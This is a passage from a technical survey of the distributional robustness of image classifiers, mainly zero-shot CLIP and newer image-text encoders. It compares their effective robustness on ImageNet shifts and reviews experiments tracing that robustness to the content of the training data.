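Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The collection included the 78 ordinary models, 86 with an explicit robustness technique, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet. Reference accuracy predicted the ordinary models' accuracy under shift well, with an R² of 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet and on single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 on single frames from YTBB-Robust. The YTBB-Robust fit is probably looser because that dataset's classes match ImageNet's poorly.

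Much research on robustness had used synthetic shifts, on the assumption that a model that withstands noise and blur would also do better on new photographs. To check this with the testbed, the team computed ρ on a synthetic test and on ImageNetV2 for each model outside the ordinary group, then correlated the two. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Several models had a high ρ on the synthetic tests and a ρ near zero on ImageNetV2.

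Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated more closely with robustness on new datasets than average corruption robustness did, and adversarial robustness correlated more closely with consistency across video frames. However, no synthetic test consistently predicted natural robustness, and training on brightened or blurred images did not raise ρ much on new datasets, despite these correlations.

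Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and even there the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the largest were these:

| Model | Extra training data | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | A version of ImageNet with 11,000 classes | +2.1 pp |
| ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram pictures | +1.5 pp |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million pictures from Google's internal JFT collection | +1.1 pp |
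| ResNet-101 | The same JFT collection | −0.2 pp |

The EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 pp on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 pp predicted by the line, which is a small improvement for hundreds of times more data. The ResNet-101 shows that more data alone does not guarantee effective robustness. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's pictures, and on 125, 250 or 500 of its classes. This changed accuracy but not ρ. They suspected that the variety or the quality of the labels mattered more than the quantity, but they could not test this by cutting down a single dataset, because a random part of ImageNet is as varied in kind as the whole.

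Robustness techniques hardly help on new photographs, but drawings and other renditions are a partial exception. On ImageNet-R, models with extra data reached a ρ of up to +29.1 pp. Combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave a ρ of +11.2 pp without extra data. One adversarially trained network met both requirements, with a ρ of +22.7 pp and a τ of +5.7 pp. Robustness techniques may help more on drawings because altering the textures of training photographs makes them a little more like drawings.

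Taori and colleagues concluded that more data would probably not close the gap and that new algorithms were needed.

### Zero-shot CLIP on seven natural shifts

A few months later, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They used the same measure on seven natural shifts (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and the two sets of video frames) and averaged the scores.

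Zero-shot CLIP models in a range of sizes all lay well above the line for ImageNet models, and the gap between reference accuracy and average shifted accuracy shrank by up to 75%. For comparison, a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy as the best CLIP model makes five times as many mistakes on the shifted sets as on the matching ImageNet classes. Its average shifted accuracy is about 40%, so its reference accuracy on those classes must be about 88%, a gap of about 48 percentage points. A 75% reduction would leave a gap of about 12 points.

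Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, list the ResNet-101's accuracy on each set, which allows a comparison test by test:

| Test set | ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 pp |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 pp |
| ImageNet-Vid (video frames) | 62.8% | 92.3% | +29.5 pp |
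| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 pp |
| YouTube-BB (video frames) | 53.1% | 91.9% | +38.8 pp |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 pp |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 pp |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.2% | +74.5 pp |

The video scores are averages of accuracy on single frames and on the worst frame of a group. The differences are close to ρ on ImageNetV2 but only a rough guide on the other sets, because one network stands in for the fitted line. (Another published evaluation gives the ResNet-101 36.6% on ObjectNet.)

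CLIP's advantage is smallest on ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's procedure, and grows as the pictures look less like ImageNet's. The 74.5 pp gap on ImageNet-A is misleading because that set was built to make ResNet-50 networks fail, and a ResNet-101 is closely related to them. Taori and colleagues found that above a ResNet-50's accuracy, each further point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so a slightly better ImageNet model scores much higher there. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), with 88.3% on ImageNet, gets 84.9% on ImageNet-A, which is higher than CLIP's score.

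EfficientNet-L2 also beat CLIP on ImageNetV2, by 80.2% to 70.1%. On the other five sets, zero-shot CLIP was more accurate than any earlier model in the comparison, although its ImageNet accuracy was 12 pp lower than EfficientNet-L2's. CLIP's high ρ therefore made it the best choice in early 2021 for sketches or video frames, but not for new photographs like ImageNet's.

#### Using each dataset's own class names

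Part of CLIP's lead comes from its ability to use each dataset's own class names. An ImageNet classifier can only choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so when a test set has different classes, researchers have to map one set to the other. For example, YouTube-BB has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks. The usual solution is to count a prediction of "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver" as "person", which misses most people. CLIP can use "person" directly as a class name.

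Radford and colleagues found that CLIP's average ρ was about 5 pp higher with classifiers built from each dataset's own class names than with a single classifier built from ImageNet's names. The gain came mostly from the few datasets whose classes fit ImageNet's badly. On YouTube-BB single frames, CLIP scores 95.2% with the dataset's own names, but with ImageNet's names it scores about the same as a linear probe they trained on ImageNet, which gets 68.7%. Even on ObjectNet, whose classes were meant to coincide with ImageNet's, using the dataset's own names raised accuracy by 2.3 pp. This explains why published ObjectNet figures for the same model differ, with 70.0% in some papers and 72.3% in others.

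The 5 pp reflect CLIP's flexibility, since they come from giving it better class names for the same images. They are a small part of its average lead over the ResNet-101, which is about 39 pp. However, class names account for much of the lead on the video datasets in the table, and for none of it on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, which use ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

#### How firm the result is

CLIP differs from a ResNet-101 in several ways, including the amount and variety of its training data, its use of captions and the absence of training on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues did not claim to know which of these differences mattered. They found that CLIP's robustness advantage mostly disappeared when they trained a classifier on ImageNet's labels on top of its features. They also acknowledged that their evaluation was not strictly zero-shot, because they repeatedly checked accuracy on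 full validation sets while developing CLIP.

Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement with six smaller CLIP models and found a positive ρ on the natural shifts for all of them. They paired four of these with ImageNet-trained networks of the same architecture, which makes it possible to compute a τ. They state that CLIP improved on its counterparts in raw accuracy on every set except ImageNetV2, but their own table does not bear this out for the vision transformers. Against the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32, CLIP's version was better only on sketches and renditions:

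| Test set | ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet | Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 78.7% | 63.4% | |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.2% | 55.7% | −15.4 pp |
| ImageNet-Vid | 77.7% | 74.0% | −3.7 pp |
| YouTube-BB | 63.6% | 61.0% | −2.6 pp |
| ImageNet-A | 33.6% | 31.4% | −2.3 pp |
| ObjectNet | 43.8% | 43.6% | −0.2 pp |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.6% | 42.4% | +9.9 pp |
| ImageNet-R | 44.7% | 69.3% | +24.6 pp |

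CLIP is 15 pp behind on ImageNet but nearly level on most of the shifted sets, and a high ρ means that the gap shrinks in this way. How useful this is depends on the type of image. The small CLIP is clearly better on drawings, but no better or somewhat worse on new photographs of ordinary objects.

### Where zero-shot CLIP is weak

The seven shifts consist of pictures that people took, drew or posted online, and CLIP learned from such pictures. CLIP's advantage does not extend to every other kind of test.

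#### Altered pictures

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on synthetic shifts (corrupted pictures, restyled pictures and adversarial attacks). CLIP models were on average 11.8 pp less accurate on these than ImageNet networks with the same architecture. This is largely what one would expect from models that were 14 to 17 pp less accurate on ImageNet, though Wang and colleagues describe it as a serious loss of robustness. They also report that ρ was about the same for both groups. CLIP therefore has no special advantage on synthetic shifts, and the smaller CLIP models are less accurate on them in absolute terms.

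CLIP, however, loses much more accuracy than an ImageNet-trained model when the name of a wrong class is printed on the picture. Wang and colleagues printed such a name in eight places on each ImageNet picture, for example "boathouse" on a picture of a bald eagle. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 fell from 84.2% to 80.1%, while CLIP's ViT-B/16 fell from 66.9% to 45.6% and gave the printed class as its answer a quarter of the time. On tiny CIFAR-10 pictures with four printed labels, the same CLIP model got only 9.5% right, about chance level. A network that learns from captions also learns to read, and the class name in the picture is close to the caption for the wrong class. The ImageNet networks have no such link between letters and classes, so the printed words affect them only as visual clutter.

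The corruption results are also becoming dated. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, the standard collection, are now familiar to models trained on the web, because the web is full of blurred and heavily compressed pictures. Recent models score close to the maximum, possibly because they saw the same distortions in training. Li and colleagues therefore made six new distortions that are rare even on the web. These are hard for Gemini and GPT-4o, but the best models now match or beat the best human observers on them.

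#### Particular kinds of difficulty

Average accuracy over a test set can hide which kinds of picture are hard to classify. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on ImageNet-X, a version of ImageNet's validation set in which annotators marked what is unusual about each picture. For each of ten such factors, they plotted accuracy on the marked pictures against accuracy on the whole set to get a ρ.

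CLIP models were more robust than the others on six factors: unusual colour, texture or shape, objects that are larger or smaller than usual, and unusual subtypes of a class. They were about equal on unusual backgrounds, and less robust than ImageNet models on unusual poses and on objects only partly in view. The result for poses is a little surprising because CLIP scores highly on ObjectNet, whose makers deliberately varied the objects' poses. Tu and colleagues suspect that the augmentations in CLIP's training help with some factors and harm others, but they did not test this. The source of the training images also mattered, since models trained on the public LAION collection coped better with unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's own data coped better with unusual poses.

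#### Pictures unlike those on the web

Zero-shot CLIP scores 88.4% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, while logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest classifiers, scores 92.5%. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for images resembling these digits and found almost none. They concluded that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness of deep learning and instead relies on its training data being so varied that nearly every image it is given will resemble something in it, an assumption that MNIST shows is easy to violate.

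The failure comes more from matching images to captions than from the image encoder. A linear probe on CLIP's features gets 99.2% on the same digits, so the encoder separates them almost perfectly, but the caption vectors for "0" to "9" are not well aligned with the image features of the matching digits. On house numbers from street photographs, zero-shot CLIP gets only 51.0%.

Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was also weak on tasks including classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue, recognising German traffic signs, and judging the distance to the nearest car. They caution that the tumour task is perhaps an unfair test, since hardly any human could do it without training either. Zero-shot CLIP beat a linear classifier on a ResNet-50's features on 16 of 27 datasets. It was usually 10 to 25 pp worse than a fully trained linear classifier on CLIP's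 own features, and came within 3 pp on only five datasets, all of which show everyday things such as food, pets and common objects.

These failures do not lower CLIP's ρ, because calculating ρ requires two test sets with the same classes and a trend among ordinary models. A satellite dataset on which CLIP has never been accurate is not included in the average over seven shifts. A high ρ on the ImageNet family is therefore not a good reason to expect the model to work on images from a hospital or a wildlife reserve.

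### Newer encoders and general multimodal models

Since 2021 several groups have trained larger image-text models on billions of captioned pictures. The advantage might shrink as models get better, because there is less room above the line near 100%. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's family of such models, PE-core, and compares it with Google's SigLIP 2 and CoCa. The last two rows of the table are models that learned from ImageNet's labels, with scores from Radford and colleagues.

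| Model | Trained on ImageNet's labels? | ImageNet | V2 | ObjectNet | A | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | No | 76.2 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 77.2 | 88.9 | 60.2 |
| PE-core B (small) | No | 78.4 | 71.7 | 71.9 | 62.4 | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | No | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 77.4 |
| PE-core G (large) | No | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 76.5 |
| CoCa | No | 86.3 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 77.6 |
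| Linear probe on CLIP | Final layer only | 85.4 | 75.9 | 66.2 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 57.4 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | Yes | 88.3 | 80.2 | 68.5 | 84.9 | 74.7 | 47.6 |

(All figures are percentages. ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have fewer classes than ImageNet, so a score above the ImageNet column does not mean that the shifted pictures are easier.)

The large PE-core and the linear probe on CLIP both have 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet, so they can be compared on the shifted sets without a fitted line. PE-core is ahead by 4.3 pp on ImageNetV2, 12.3 pp on ImageNet-R, 17.3 pp on ImageNet-A, 19.1 pp on sketches and 22.0 pp on ObjectNet. The zero-shot advantage therefore persists at an accuracy that was close to the best in the world in 2020. The probe may still have a little of CLIP's robustness, in which case the comparison understates PE-core's lead over ordinary models.

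By Baek and colleagues' line, a model with 85.4% on ImageNet should get 75.4% on ImageNetV2, so PE-core G has a ρ of +4.8 pp, compared with +5.8 pp for CLIP. On the probit scale, however, both models lie about 0.16 above the line. Assuming that the line continues straight at this accuracy, PE-core G has a smaller ρ because the same probit distance spans fewer percentage points near 100%. Four years of larger datasets and better training have raised accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but have hardly changed how far the models lie above the trend on ImageNetV2.

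Zero-shot models with similar ImageNet accuracy can have quite different values of ρ. The small PE-core is 2.2 pp better than the 2021 CLIP on ImageNet and 5.9 pp better on sketches, but 14.8 pp worse on ImageNet-A. It is a smaller network and takes smaller images (224 pixels instead of 336), which may matter for ImageNet-A's difficult photographs. A claim about the zero-shot advantage therefore needs to name the model and the test.

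The newer encoders still do poorly on some datasets. PE-core G's accuracy on ObjectNet falls from 88.2% to 79.0% when it classifies among all 313 classes instead of the 113 shared with ImageNet. It gets 62.3% on Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from homes around the world, and 41.1% on the plant and animal species of iNaturalist. The older SigLIP 2 scores lower on each of these tests.

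The newer models seem to keep their lead after training on a few labelled examples. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on the features of the medium-sized PE-core, with 16 ImageNet images per class, averages 82.8% accuracy on four shifted test sets. The best published method for CLIP reaches 61.6% with as many examples, though most of that difference must come from PE-core being a better encoder. Adding features from DINOv3, a strong encoder trained on images without captions, lowered PE-core's average to 81.8%.

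#### Chat models as classifiers

General multimodal models such as GPT-4o and Gemini can also classify images when asked to pick one from a list of class names. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, tested seven of them on ImageNet and several shifted sets. The table adds the ImageNetV2 accuracy that Baek and colleagues' line predicts, and the resulting ρ.

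| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 71.6% | 65% | +6 pp |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 75.8% | 63% | +13 pp |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9% | 69.8% | 62% | +8 pp |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 54.5% | 50% | +4 pp |
| o4-mini | 55.9% | 47.0% | 43% | +4 pp |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.5% | 49.4% | 43% | +6 pp |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.2% | 48.2% | 37% | +11 pp |

All seven models lie above the line, most by about as much as zero-shot CLIP. GPT-4o gets 84.4% on ImageNet-R and 67.3% on sketches, in the range of the small image-text encoders and well below the large ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to current systems.

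The values of ρ may overstate robustness. Gemini 2.0 Flash does better on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, which none of the 78 ordinary models in the 2020 testbed did. A model can get above the line by losing accuracy on both tests for reasons unrelated to the pictures, as it would if it guessed at random on half of them. Chat models can lose accuracy like this in several ways. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that chat models sometimes answer with a class that is not on the list, and that the order of the pictures and the number in each request change the score. For one model, LLaVA-OneVision, accuracy on the same pictures was 43.4% or 62.0% depending on how the researchers posed the question and matched the answer to a class. Since the procedure alone can change accuracy by 19 pp, a ρ of 4 to 13 pp is weak evidence of robustness.

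Kisel and colleagues also had annotators relabel 31,250 ImageNet validation pictures from 625 classes, allowing several correct labels per picture. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, and that of the largest SigLIP 2, an image-text encoder, rose from 84.1% to 87.1%. Accuracy barely changed for models that had learned from ImageNet's labels. EfficientNet-L2 went from 88.2% to 88.9%, and EVA-02, the most accurate, from 90.1% to 90.0%. These models seem to have learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including its mistakes, and lost that advantage when the labels improved.

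The original labels thus understate the reference accuracy of zero-shot models by several points relative to ordinary models. If correcting them raises a zero-shot model's reference accuracy by 3 pp and the line stays where it is, the model's predicted shifted accuracy rises by about as much, and ρ falls. Correcting the labels of the shifted test would raise ρ. ImageNetV2 copies ImageNet's procedure and probably has similar errors, so the two corrections may roughly cancel, but Kisel and colleagues relabelled only ImageNet. Until someone relabels both, the lead of 5 or 6 pp on ImageNetV2 is uncertain by a large fraction of its size. Label errors of a few points cannot explain the leads of around 20 pp on ObjectNet and sketches.

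## What in CLIP's training produces the advantage

Most of zero-shot CLIP's lead on sketches and unusual viewpoints probably comes from its training. It differs from an ImageNet classifier in at least six ways:

- It trained on 400 million images, about 300 times as many as ImageNet has.
- Those images came from all over the web.
- They came with captions instead of class labels.
- Its classifier is a set of written class names.
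- Its training used a contrastive loss, the image-caption matching described earlier.
- It never trained for the task of sorting pictures into ImageNet's classes.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested each of these factors except the absence of task training. It concluded that the dataset's content accounts for almost all of CLIP's effective robustness (ρ), its shifted accuracy beyond what its reference accuracy predicts. Later work mostly supports this conclusion but suggests that different content matters for drawings than for photographs.

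### Dataset size

Fang and colleagues did not test the effect of dataset size themselves, but relied on the earlier finding that training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves the model on the same line. This seems to hold for web data too. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding from the developers of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, that their models trained on 15 million images or fewer share a trend with OpenAI's models.

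In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) pretrained networks on random subsets of Google's JFT dataset and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. The highest ρ a network reached during fine-tuning rose with the amount of JFT data, up to about 32 million images, though they could not rule out that differences in pretraining quality caused the increase. More data of a different kind may therefore help a model that is later fine-tuned, even though size alone does not raise a model above the line when its training data and the reference data are of the same kind.

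### Captions, class names and the contrastive loss

To test the effect of captions separately, Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions, a dataset of images with both class labels and the text that originally accompanied them. They started with the web addresses published with ImageNet and kept the Flickr photographs that were in the benchmark's 1,000 classes and its training set. They then collected each photograph's title, description and tags from Flickr. The dataset has 463,622 images, and the text contains the class name for 94% of them.

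They then trained a ResNet-50 on these images both as a CLIP model with the captions and as an ordinary classifier with the labels. Both versions followed roughly the same trend on most of the natural shifts, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The best caption-trained model got 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. Starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not ρ.

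This shows that captions are not enough to produce the advantage when the pictures are ImageNet's. They might still matter when the pictures are more varied. Fang and colleagues therefore turned to YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness, and trained a classifier with almost no use of language:

1. Pretrain a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches it to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair.
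2. Search each title and description for the names of ImageNet's classes, and keep the images whose text matches exactly one class.
3. Fine-tune the network on the kept images, with the matching class as the label.

Only 11.4% of the images, about 1.7 million, passed the search. The classifier still reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Its ρ was similar to CLIP's and higher than that of ImageNet models. The classifier's labels came from captions, but it had no text encoder and used only a class name from each caption, so learning from whole sentences is not necessary for the advantage.

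*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi et al., 2023) got a similar result at higher accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifier trained on 2.4 million labelled images from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC was about as accurate and robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images. The task had only 100 classes, so the classifier had about 24,000 images per class, compared with roughly 1,300 in ImageNet. The paper measures robustness by average accuracy on the shifted tests rather than by ρ, but comparing models with similar reference accuracy serves much the same purpose.

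Newer experiments suggest that captions may still contribute a little to CLIP's advantage. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on similar mixtures of photographs and drawings. Both became more robust as the mixture became more varied, but CLIP was consistently somewhat ahead, which they think may be due to the richer information in captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to supervised training raises accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Accuracy on ordinary test images also rises, so some or all of the gain may be what the line predicts from that increase.

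Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO, a method that uses no text, on the same 10 million web images with the same type of network. Linear probes on the two encoders scored 65.8% and 66.4% on ImageNet, and 53.0% and 53.5% on ImageNetV2. Liu and colleagues conclude that data, not language, governs robustness, but their comparison cannot show where a zero-shot model's advantage comes from, because neither probe has any effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Baek and colleagues' line predicts 53.0% and 53.6% for models with these ImageNet accuracies. Captions did help with fine distinctions. CLIP's probe scored 74.7% on a dataset of car models, compared with 54.1% for DINO's.

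The class names that CLIP uses at test time are also an unlikely cause. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred ways of writing the captions for a trained CLIP model, including bare class names and class names surrounded by random words. Some versions raised ρ, but only by making the model less accurate, as random guessing does. Good wording raises accuracy on both tests.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR and similar contrastive methods had little or no effective robustness. Together with the results on ImageNet-Captions, this shows that the contrastive loss alone does not produce CLIP's advantage.

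### Using a model without training it on the task

Andreassen and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a large ResNet trained on JFT's class labels, without captions, a text encoder or a contrastive loss. They used a hand-made map from JFT's classes to ImageNet's and tested the ResNet without training it on ImageNet. The ResNet matched zero-shot CLIP's ρ on ImageNetV2, although it was about 5 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet.

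Language therefore isn't necessary for a high ρ on ImageNetV2, where CLIP's lead is smallest. Andreassen and colleagues infer that zero-shot use plays a significant role, because such networks lose their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 when they are fully fine-tuned on ImageNet.

Zero-shot use alone does not produce the advantage, however. The CLIP models that Fang and colleagues trained on ImageNet-Captions also classified pictures by comparing them with written class names, but they stayed on the ordinary trend. The difference is that they had learned from ImageNet's own pictures. The advantage seems to require varied pretraining data and no later training on the reference data. Some of the gain may also come from using ImageNet as the reference test, since its pictures are familiar to ImageNet classifiers but not to CLIP.

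### Mixing data from different sources

If the content of the data matters most, some web datasets should work better than others. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models on six sources, with 5 to 15 million images each: YFCC (Flickr), LAION and Conceptual Captions (general web pages), RedCaps (Reddit), Shutterstock (stock pictures) and WIT (Wikipedia). No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, RedCaps gave the highest ρ on ObjectNet, and all six produced the same trend on ImageNetV2.

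Mixing training sources averaged their robustness instead of combining their strengths. Models trained on equal parts of YFCC and LAION fell between the trends for the two sources, whether the total was 15 or 30 million images. Changing the proportions moved the trend smoothly from one to the other. Averaging the outputs of two models trained separately on YFCC and LAION gave the same trend as training one model on the mixture, which offers a way to predict the effect of adding a new source without training on the mixture.

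Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a model like the Gaussian one described earlier, in which each dataset has its own direction θ separating the class means and its own signal-to-noise ratio r. A classifier trained on data with direction θ_train learns roughly this direction. The probit of its accuracy on a test set is then proportional to cos(θ_test, θ_train) × r_test. The remaining factor depends on the amount of training data, its noise and the training method, but it is the same for every test set. It therefore cancels when we divide the probit for the shifted test by the probit for the reference test:

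slope = [cos(θ_shift, θ_train) × r_shift] / [cos(θ_ref, θ_train) × r_ref]

This is why more data of the same kind moves a model along its line, while data of a different kind puts it on another line. For example, suppose the shifted direction is 60° from the reference direction and r is the same for both tests. Here is what happens to a model with 84% reference accuracy, which has a probit of 1:

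| Training data | Angle from the reference direction | Slope | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 0° | 0.50 | 69% |
| Another source | 30° | 1.00 | 84% |
| Equal mixture of the two | 15° | 0.73 | 77% |

Mixing the datasets averages their directions, so the slope for the mixture always lies between the slopes for its parts. Adding a weaker source can therefore lower ρ on a particular test, even though it makes the dataset more varied.

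The same theory suggests that a robust model can pass on some of its robustness when it is used to select another model's training data. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to discard web images that matched their text poorly. In the Gaussian model, such a filter always improves the slope, but never beyond the slope of the filtering model. Some of the robustness of models trained on LAION may thus come from OpenAI's CLIP, though Nguyen and colleagues did not test this on real data.

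### Whether CLIP has already seen the test pictures

Many of the pictures in the test sets came from the web, as did CLIP's training data, so the two could overlap. When Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP, they searched its training data for near-copies of test pictures from 35 datasets, then compared accuracy on each full test set with accuracy on the pictures that had no copy. The median overlap was about 2%, and removing the copies rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

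A model could also benefit from having trained on many sketches that closely resemble the test sketches without being copies. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* examined this with the public dataset LAION-400M. The paper measured the similarity of two pictures by the cosine between their vectors from a CLIP image encoder. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch pictures had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had nothing similar in LAION-400M, and up to 69% of those that had a near-duplicate there.

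That correlation doesn't prove that the similar pictures cause the accuracy, because common objects are probably both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web. The researchers therefore removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again:

1. For each test picture, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and record the similarity.
2. Delete every LAION picture that is more similar to the test picture than this.
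3. Train a new CLIP model on the remaining pictures.

The pruning started from a deduplicated version of LAION with 200 million images, plus ImageNet's training images with simple captions. The pruned LAION is no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

| Pictures removed | ImageNet | V2 | ObjectNet | A | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 59.7% | 44.0% | 23.3% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
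| 8.3 million, too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 59.5% | 44.1% | 22.7% | 69.4% | 44.8% |
| 12.4 million, too similar to any of the six tests | 68.1% | 58.6% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

The trend for ImageNet models predicts about 14% accuracy on sketches for a model with 68% on ImageNet. Pruning against the sketches therefore reduced ρ from 36 pp to about 31 pp. Accuracy barely changed on the sets of photographs. Training images similar to the test images explain some of CLIP's accuracy on drawings, but only a small part of its advantage.

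### Removing every drawing

The pruned data still contained drawings, though not the ones closest to the test pictures. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked how CLIP would do on drawings if trained only on natural images. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural (fine, realistic texture), rendition (simplified or flat texture, as in a sketch or painting) or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on these labels and set them strictly enough that about 98% of the images they accepted would be of the right kind.

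This gave two datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. The team also cleaned the test sets, since several of them contained pictures of the wrong kind. ImageNet-R, for example, included some natural images. They then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each and tested them on the cleaned sets:

| Training images | Average on five photograph tests | Average on seven rendition tests |
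|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so more photographs would probably not make up for it. The model trained on natural images had about the same ρ as models trained on all of LAION on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but a much lower ρ on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that models trained on web data only appear to generalise to new styles, because they have already seen those styles in training.

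#### Why the two removals give different answers

If the test set contains a sketch of a dog, pruning by similarity removes similar dog sketches from the training data but keeps sketches of cats, cars and chairs. A model can learn from these how line drawings relate to photographs, and combine this with what it learns about dogs from photographs. A model trained only on natural images can't do this because it sees no drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset, down from at least 7.9% before pruning, so most of the drawings had survived.

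Kempf and colleagues tested this explanation directly. They trained CLIP on photographs and various sets of drawings, then measured its accuracy on sketches of a fixed group of classes:

| Training data in addition to photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, such as clip art and paintings, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, plus sketches of objects that are not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
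| Other styles, plus sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

A model trained without any sketches of the tested classes closed about 70% of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on everything. This is probably why pruning reduced performance so little, though Kempf and colleagues caution that other factors could contribute. Their models were also small, with a base dataset of about half a million images, but results were consistent with up to 10 million.

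Training on sketches of other classes does not always help. When those classes were among the possible answers, accuracy on the tested classes was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches. The model may have learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes it saw as sketches in training. Results were worse still on Quickdraw, a set of very rough drawings, where a model trained on some of the classes got 50.7% on those classes and 1.7% on the others.

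CLIP's accuracy on drawings is therefore real, but it depends on the web containing many drawings, so it gives little reason to expect good results on styles that are rare there. Neither near-duplicates nor renditions explain the advantage on photographs. The remaining explanations are the variety of the training photographs and the absence of training on ImageNet, and these experiments do not separate the two.

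### What differs inside a robust model

Since the training data usually aren't public, it would be useful to recognise a robust model from its features alone. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 robust zero-shot CLIP encoders with less robust networks of the same architectures. In many of the robust encoders, a few entries of the image vector, called outlier features, are far larger than the rest.

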